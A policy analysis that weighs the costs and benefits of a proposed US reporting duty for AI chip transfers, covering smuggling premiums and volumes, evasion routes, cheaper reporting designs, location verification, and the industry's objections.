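Castillo-Carniglia, Webster and Wintemute (2019), in *Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies*, studied the laws that took effect in Washington in December 2014 and in Oregon in August 2015. They compared each state with a "synthetic control", an average of states without such a law, weighted to match the state's earlier record of handgun checks. By the end of 2018, Oregon had recorded 18 percent more checks than its control, and Washington only 4 percent more.

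To see whether chance could explain these results, the researchers repeated the analysis for 27 states that had passed no law. Two of them showed a larger change than Oregon, so Oregon's increase is suggestive but not conclusive. Washington's was well within the normal variation.

Results from other states are also mixed. A review, *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, reports that background checks rose in Delaware but not in Colorado. It mentions low compliance and weak enforcement as possible reasons why checks did not rise in some states. In Washington, opponents held an "I will not comply" rally at the state capital.

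Washington's sellers may also have needed time to adapt. Private sales made up 1.3 percent of the state's checks in the law's first year and 4.8 percent in the last year studied. With a share that small, even a large change in private sellers' behaviour would hardly show in the total.

These studies count background checks rather than sales, so they can't measure the compliance rate. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* notes that nobody has a reliable measure of private gun transfers, although surveys suggest that people get 28 to 43 percent of their guns from someone other than a licensed dealer.

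In a national survey that Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues cite, about 57 percent of private gun transfers went ahead without a background check in states that didn't require one for private sales, compared with 26 percent in states that did. The law probably explains part of the difference, but states that pass such laws may already have had more careful sellers. Some of the 26 percent may also have been exempt, such as transfers to relatives.

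The duty to report lost or stolen guns is a second comparison, because the reference duty also covers lost chips. *Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households* used a 2019 survey to compare what 2,950 gun owners believed about their state's laws with the laws themselves. In states that required owners to report a lost or stolen gun, 64 percent of gun owners knew about the requirement. Eleven percent of owners wrongly believed that their state did not require checks for private sales, and many others were unsure. The survey did not measure whether owners made the required reports, and some who knew the law may have ignored it.

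Gun owners also have motives that chip dealers mostly lack. In *Gun owners' assessment of gun safety policy*, 86.5 percent of the 237 owners who always opposed universal background checks believed that the checks would lead to a gun registry. Chip brokers object to naming their customers for commercial reasons. They also work under regular contracts with firms that keep invoices, which makes a missing report easier to find.

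Based on the gun survey, a reasonable first guess is that about a quarter of universities and other occasional sellers would not file. The rate would probably be lower for brokers and asset disposition firms. The share of chips that went unreported would be smaller than the share of sellers that failed to file, because occasional sellers tend to sell small lots.

### What smugglers earn

AI chip prices rose much faster in China than in the United States during 2026. In 2025 an industry executive put the mark-up on banned Nvidia chips at 30 to 50 percent, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. That would be $7,500 to $12,500 on a $25,000 chip.

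By the end of April 2026, a server with eight B300s cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China, compared with $550,000 in the United States. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report based on four industry sources, linked the rise in the Chinese price to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling. The sources said supply had become scarcer after US authorities prosecuted a co-founder of Supermicro in March.

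In June traders told the Financial Times that the price had passed 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, which summarises that report, gives a typical US price of $400,000. In late November, Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. That multiple implies a higher US price than OODA Loop's, perhaps because the two sources cover different configurations or sellers. Some buyers may have paid much less than the asking price.

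Older chips have a smaller premium. James reported that the price of used A100 servers in China had roughly tripled, to as much as $82,000. The price in Core 4's October listing was about $50,000.

| Date | Server | Price in China | US price | Gap per chip | Gap compared with a $30 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | B300 | $1 million | $550,000 | $56,000 | 1,900 times |
| June 2026 | B300 | $1.1 million | $400,000 | $88,000 | 2,900 times |
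| June 2026 | A100 | Up to $82,000 | About $50,000 (October) | Up to $4,000 | 130 times |
| November 2026 | B300 | Up to $3.4 million | About $570,000–680,000 | Up to $350,000 | 12,000 times |

The gap has to cover several middlemen, transport, seized shipments and the risk of prison, so it isn't all profit, and the buyer gets a machine Nvidia won't service. But a $30 filing cost is negligible next to any of these figures. Suppose a smuggler kept the whole April premium and expected a 25 percent chance of being caught. Only a fine of more than $225,000 a chip, or the threat of prison, would make the sale unattractive. Adding $30 to the smuggler's costs would lower that threshold by $120.

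### How many chips reach China

Estimates of smuggling depend heavily on how much of it stays hidden. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 comes from a simulation of two routes: shell companies that buy small numbers of chips from resellers, and working cloud companies that serve as fronts and buy much larger numbers from server makers. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they consider the sellers' figures unreliable.

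*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, combines two estimates of chip diversion for 2024 and 2025. One starts from indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The combined median is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The number of physical chips is lower because newer chips are faster than the H100.

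| Estimate of chips smuggled | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the figure above | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |

The three estimates make the evidence look more consistent than it is, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, based its figure on Grunewald and Fist's, and Epoch AI modelled its count of Chinese sellers on the same work. All three rely on many of the same news reports.

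The chance of detection is the weakest input. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found 10 to 80 percent of smuggling, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them were true, the total smuggled would be about 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and about 3 million at 10 percent.

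Some records give a minimum for the scale of smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study from the non-profit C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Nvidia disputes that smuggling matters much and called it "a drop in the bucket" (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

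Most of the chips in the known diversion cases were probably new. Two alleged cases, involving Supermicro servers and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. A reporting duty that covered only used chips would therefore do little about the largest known routes. The reference duty also covers first sales.

### Would reporting add to smuggling or expose it?

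A reporting requirement could hardly reduce what BIS knows about domestic sales, because if a seller ignored the requirement, BIS would know as much about its sales as it does today.

The duty could still do some harm by pushing sales away from marketplaces that check buyers. If those marketplaces also filed transfer reports, a seller that wanted to avoid reporting might sell privately instead, where nobody checks the buyer and a smuggler's front company could buy more easily. Few sellers would give up a marketplace's buyers and payment protection to avoid a reporting cost of $10 to $30 a chip, but a seller worried about confidentiality might leave.

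Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (2026) in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that each sale between the chip designer and the user is an opportunity for smuggling. Transfer reports could help by showing who the buyer was in each sale. BIS could then look for a company that keeps buying servers but has no data centre, or for a chip whose ownership record stops.

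A list of owners doesn't show where the chips are, though. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. A transfer record alone would have shown that Megaspeed had bought 136,000 chips and sold none, so it took a count to find the discrepancy. According to 정 (2026), *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, BIS had also found high-end chips still in their boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024.

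Missing reports would also be a poor sign of smuggling if many lawful sellers forgot to file. Suppose there are 10,000 domestic sales a year, ten of them are to smugglers, and none of those ten is reported to BIS. If a quarter of lawful sellers fail to file, about 2,500 reports are missing and only about 1 in 250 involves smuggling. If just 2 percent fail to file, about 1 in 21 missing reports involves smuggling. Helping universities comply would therefore do more for enforcement than the small number of chips they own suggests.

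The duty would probably barely change the amount of smuggling at first and give BIS some additional leads. Those leads could reduce smuggling later, but only if BIS had the staff to follow them up.

### Sales abroad

An American owner would gain little by selling its chips to a foreign buyer to avoid a report. Such a sale can be lawful, but the reference duty covers it too, and the seller might also need an export licence. Even if the sale did avoid the duty, a broker with a reporting cost of $30 a chip would save only $240 on an eight-chip server, probably less than the cost of shipping it overseas.

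Later sales between foreign companies are a bigger gap. BIS can claim authority over a controlled chip wherever it goes, but a Malaysian firm with no business in the United States has less to fear from a BIS fine. A buyer that wanted to hide its purchases from the US government might therefore prefer chips that were already abroad. A duty limited to foreign sales, like the one in Grunewald and Fist's draft, would instead make domestic buyers slightly more attractive.

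### Rental in place of sale

Owners could also avoid reporting by renting out their chips instead of selling them. Buyers and sellers have switched between sales and rentals under recent US restrictions. When the price of a B300 server in China reached $1 million in April, some companies looked into renting instead, at up to 190,000 yuan (about $27,000) a month, according to The Standard. Three years of rent at that rate would cost about as much as the server.

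Chinese companies could also rent chips that stayed in other countries. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quoted the investor Stephen Wu: "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it." The November rule on overseas data centres has since restricted much of this business.

That rule pushed some chips from rental to sale. Within a week of its taking effect, sellers were offering thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centres renting computing power to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, citing CNBC). The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, said the rule was the direct cause. Data centres in Asia also began looking for American customers for their spare capacity.

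These changes followed rules or price rises that made one option unavailable or too expensive. A transfer report would be a much weaker incentive, because its $30 cost equals about 11 hours of rent for an H100 at October's average rate. A firm that already hesitated between renting out its old chips and selling them might see the report as one more reason to rent. Any owner record BIS had would still be correct, but BIS would have to ask the owner who was using the chips.

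## Which rules would collect the same information at lower cost?

BIS could get nearly the same information at much lower cost to buyers and resellers if sellers listed servers instead of chips, manufacturers supplied the serial numbers, and owners didn't have to report warranty replacements. With clear guidance and a good website as well, the broker that sells 1,000 chips a year might spend $5,700 on reporting instead of $30,400. Software that checks where chips are could replace part of a transfer report, but it can't show who owns a chip.

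The full reference duty would cost the used-chip trade roughly $20 million a year. If each chip is valued at its market price of around $40,000, the duty would have to keep about 500 chips a year away from smugglers to justify that cost.

### Exemptions and how to get around them

An exemption for small lots would help the sellers with the highest cost per chip. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer from inspections, and BIS could use the same limit for reports. The university that sells one eight-chip server would save up to $3,392, though someone there would still have to find out about the exemption. The university with 32 chips would save nothing unless it sold its four servers separately.

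Dealers could also split their sales. A broker could record a 64-chip sale as eight orders of eight chips and report none of them. The US export exemption for low-value shipments forbids splitting orders to stay under the limit, but CNAS points out that smugglers could ignore this rule as buyers. A front company that wants 64 chips can buy eight from each of eight dealers, none of whom knows about the others.

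Applying the limit to yearly totals would catch some of this. A seller could add up its own invoices to check a limit on its total sales, but the front company would still escape. A yearly limit per buyer would catch the front company, but only the buyer or BIS could add up its purchases. BIS tried a per-buyer limit in January 2025, in a rule that extended some form of chip restriction to all but 18 countries, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The rule, which the government dropped that May, let companies in most countries receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, worth about $42.5 million at $25,000 each.

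Sellers would still have to record small sales to calculate any yearly total, so the exemption would remove the form but not the bookkeeping. Logging ten one-server sales a year, at 15 minutes each, would cost a seller $200, compared with about $1,900 for ten full reports.

Exempting old models would be harder to abuse, because sellers can't split an H100 into A100s to qualify. It would also lower costs for the chips whose reporting costs are the largest share of their price. BIS would lose track of A100s, but smugglers have far less to gain from them than from newer chips.

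### Cheaper reports

The table compares the main changes BIS could make, using the firms from the earlier budgets.

| Change | Example of the yearly saving | What BIS would lose |
|---|---|---|
| No report for eight chips or fewer | $3,392 for a university selling one server | Small sales, and large ones that traders divide |
| One entry per server | $17,500 for the disposition firm | Which chips are inside |
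| Chip numbers supplied by the maker | Same saving as above | Only changes the maker doesn't know about |
| Maker reports warranty replacements | $16,400 for the small cloud provider | Nothing |
| Automated monthly filing | $3,200 for the broker | Nothing, if each file is due at the end of the month |
| Protection for honest errors | $480 for the broker, plus legal fees | Some power to punish false reports |
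| One-year delay for small firms | $21,040 for a broker with 100 chips a year | A year of small dealers' sales |

Reporting by server saves so much because an eight-chip server would need one number instead of eight. But the number alone doesn't show whether all eight chips are still inside. A dishonest dealer could sell the H100s to a smuggler and report only the sale of the gutted server.

Lists from the manufacturers would make this harder. Server makers should know which chips they installed, so BIS's website could show the eight expected serial numbers and ask the seller to confirm them. The lists may be incomplete for servers that are several years old, and they would not reflect any chips that an owner or repair shop has moved since the server was built.

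The manufacturer already knows about warranty replacements, so it could report them itself and save owners the expense. Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them from Nvidia. If 1 to 5 percent of Nvidia's 10 million chips needed replacing each year and owners reported each one separately, the reports would cost them $16 million to $82 million a year. This is an upper estimate because the controls don't cover all these chips and large cloud companies would automate their reports.

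Automated filing saves only part of the broker's time, because the broker still has to identify the buyer and fix mistakes. The $3,200 figure assumes that uploading a file from inventory software cuts the work on each sale from two hours to one.

Protection for honest errors would mainly spare sellers from paying a lawyer before they report a typing mistake. It could also give BIS better data, because sellers would have less reason to leave mistakes uncorrected. BIS would have to limit the protection to errors that a seller reports before BIS asks about them, because otherwise a smuggler could call any false report a mistake.

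A delay for small firms might save them money after the first year as well, if software companies had started selling cheap tools and large dealers had found the faults in the website. But smugglers would know which dealers didn't have to report yet.

### The four budgets under a cheaper design

The cheaper design combines several of these changes. Sellers list whole servers, spend one hour on each sale instead of two, and leave warranty replacements to the manufacturer. The design also includes a free website and clear guidance, which are assumed to lower a firm's fixed cost from $20,000 to $2,000 and the university's learning time from 40 hours to 10. The $2,000 and 10 hours are guesses, so the third column shows the cost without those two reductions.

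| Seller | Reference duty | Cheaper design, same fixed cost and learning time | Full cheaper design | Cost per chip, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker, 1,000 chips | $30,400 | $23,700 | $5,700 | $30 → $6 |
| Disposition firm, 5,000 chips | $48,000 | $26,500 | $8,500 | $10 → $2 |
| Small cloud provider, 500 chips | $38,560 | $20,330 | $2,330 | $77 → $5 |
| University, 32 chips | $3,488 | $3,296 | $896 | $109 → $28 |

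For the broker and the university, most of the saving comes from lower fixed costs and from learning the rules faster. A page on BIS's website where a surplus office can find out within five minutes whether its server is covered could therefore save more than a shorter form. The small cloud provider saves about as much from having the manufacturer report warranty replacements as from the lower fixed cost.

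Some of these savings would come from shifting costs to BIS, which would have to build the website and answer questions, and to manufacturers, which would have to supply and update their lists. Having a few manufacturers prepare the lists once should still cost less in total than having every reseller read the same labels.

### CSET's proposal for one responsible body

Location checks could take over some of the remaining work. *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown's CSET published in September 2026, favours a method that times a signal from a chip to trusted servers and back. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a short delay shows that the chip is near the server.

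The researchers looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only signal timing and physical inspections met all four criteria. Inventory software, video inspections and the mail-in inspections that CNAS had proposed did not meet the security criterion.

CSET compared the two remaining methods, physical inspections and signal timing, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. CNAS's budget for mail-in inspections helps explain why. If smugglers held 10,000 of a million chips abroad, 500 random inspections would find about five, at more than $2 million each. With 5,000 inspections, which CNAS expected to cost $11.82 million a year, the cost would fall to about $240,000 per chip found. Signal timing can check far more chips without anyone handling them.

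CSET describes the cost of location checks as "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's system would also include an independent operator to run the servers and inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

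Resellers would be most affected by CSET's proposal to make a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. It would check the chips' locations and report any in the wrong place. A small broker wouldn't have to run the checks or work out whether a strange result meant smuggling or a network fault.

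The broker would still have to say where the chips were going, because the central body can't know a resold chip's intended location unless someone supplies the new owner's name, the delivery site and the serial numbers. Those details make up most of a transfer report. IAPS also recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry.

Location checks could make the buyer's confirmation unnecessary. When a server came online at its new site, its signal could confirm the delivery. That would save the buyer about 31 minutes and the seller 15 on each sale, together worth $61.

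They would also create some new work. Avellar notes that signal timing gives little information during shipping and storage, when brokers and disposition firms usually have the chips. If the central body asked the broker about each of its 40 lots while the chips were switched off, and each answer took 30 minutes, replying would cost the broker $1,600 a year. Owners would still have to report destroyed chips, as under the CNAS registry.

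### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Nvidia already offers software that does part of this. On 30 November 2026, it announced an expansion of its export control compliance programmes. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool uses server data and signal delays to assess where chips are (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Customers can use the results to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where.

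Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1 percent of the 10 million AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which models it covers, what happens to a provider that refuses, or whether BIS will see the data outside audits.

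A provider that uses the software could reuse its list of chips for transfer reports if the software lists every chip by serial number and BIS accepts the file. That would save up to $2,000 on a sale of 500 chips.

American brokers would benefit less. Nvidia's requirement doesn't apply to them, and their chips are switched off much of the time. The tool also relies on signed self-reports, which Voltgrid News reports work only on Nvidia's newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Most of the used trade is in older A100s and H100s.

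Signal timing is also too imprecise to detect many sales. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. If a cloud provider sold its servers to a competitor across town, the chips would appear not to have moved.

### The industry's objection and the reply

Chip companies began objecting to compulsory tracking soon after Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and TechNet, another industry group, asked Congress to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" requirements. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that both groups wanted technical feasibility fully reviewed before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia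 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives disagreed in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

A prototype provides better evidence. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a defence of the bill by a Washington think tank, reports that a small team of software engineers got signal timing to work on an H100 within a few weeks, using existing software. It argues that a standard firmware update might be enough for chips already abroad. If so, the checks wouldn't have to be limited to Nvidia's newest models. But a prototype on one type of chip doesn't show how often the system would raise false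 alarms across thousands of data centres.

Smugglers could also try to fool the system by delaying a chip's replies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that this would enlarge the area where the chip could be, possibly to the whole globe, and that such a large area would itself be a warning sign.

Supporters also say the bill lets companies choose their own method, which Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* presents as a reason to consider the bill moderate. The March 2026 committee text seems to give companies less freedom, because in Rehman's reading Commerce would choose the required method. The text also addresses part of the industry's objection by limiting Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. If signal timing did not work, Commerce could instead require on-site audits,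 which are clearly feasible but could cost a small owner more than software would.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, responds to privacy concerns by saying that chip companies already collect far more data about their customers than a location check would. That may not reassure a broker, whose main worry is revealing the customer's name.

A seller can fill in a transfer report from an invoice and a list of serial numbers, so the objection about feasibility doesn't apply. The complaint about burden does, though the industry's letter would be more convincing on that point if it had included cost figures for small firms.

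### How much smuggling would a duty have to prevent?

Whether the duty is worth its cost depends on how many chips it keeps from smugglers and how much each of those chips matters:

chips to keep out each year = total yearly cost ÷ value of keeping out one chip

The table shows the estimated total cost for the used-chip trade. The number of chips comes from Standard Mobile Company's market estimate, and the costs per chip come from the disposition firm, the broker and the small cloud provider. The number of times each chip is sold is an assumption.

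| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used chips entering the market each year | 140,000 | 280,000 | 420,000 |
| Sales per chip | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Seller's cost per chip and sale | $10 | $30 | $77 |
| Buyer's cost per chip and sale | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Total private cost per year | $2.1 million | $19.6 million | $103 million |
| Chips to keep out, at $40,000 each | 53 | 490 | 2,600 |
| Chips to keep out, at $4,000 each | 525 | 4,900 | 26,000 |

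The $40,000 value is based on an estimate from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund that the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 were worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or $36,000 to $50,000 each. The $4,000 value is the largest likely gap between Chinese and U.S. prices for a used A100.

In the middle case, 490 chips is only 0.35 percent of the 140,000. If running the system cost the government another $11 million a year, as much as CNAS's full inspection programme, the reporting duty would have to stop about 765 chips a year to cover the combined cost. Under the cheaper design, stopping roughly 100 chips a year would cover the private costs of about $3.8 million.

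However, a chip's price is a poor measure of the harm it does, because what a buyer in China would pay could be far more or far less than the damage to US security. CNAS says that training a leading AI model takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips, so stopping 490 out of 140,000 might not slow any Chinese lab. Stopping 10,000 chips in one scheme could matter much more. At $40,000 each, those chips would be worth about as much as 20 years of private costs in the middle case.

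The calculation also assumes that a smuggler who loses a chip doesn't replace it. If smugglers replaced three out of every four chips they lost, the duty would have to stop about 1,960 chips a year instead of 490.

Even 490 may be hard to reach at first unless BIS hires people to follow up on the reports. Based on CBO's estimate of BIS staff costs, ten investigators would cover their cost if they stopped 60 chips a year.
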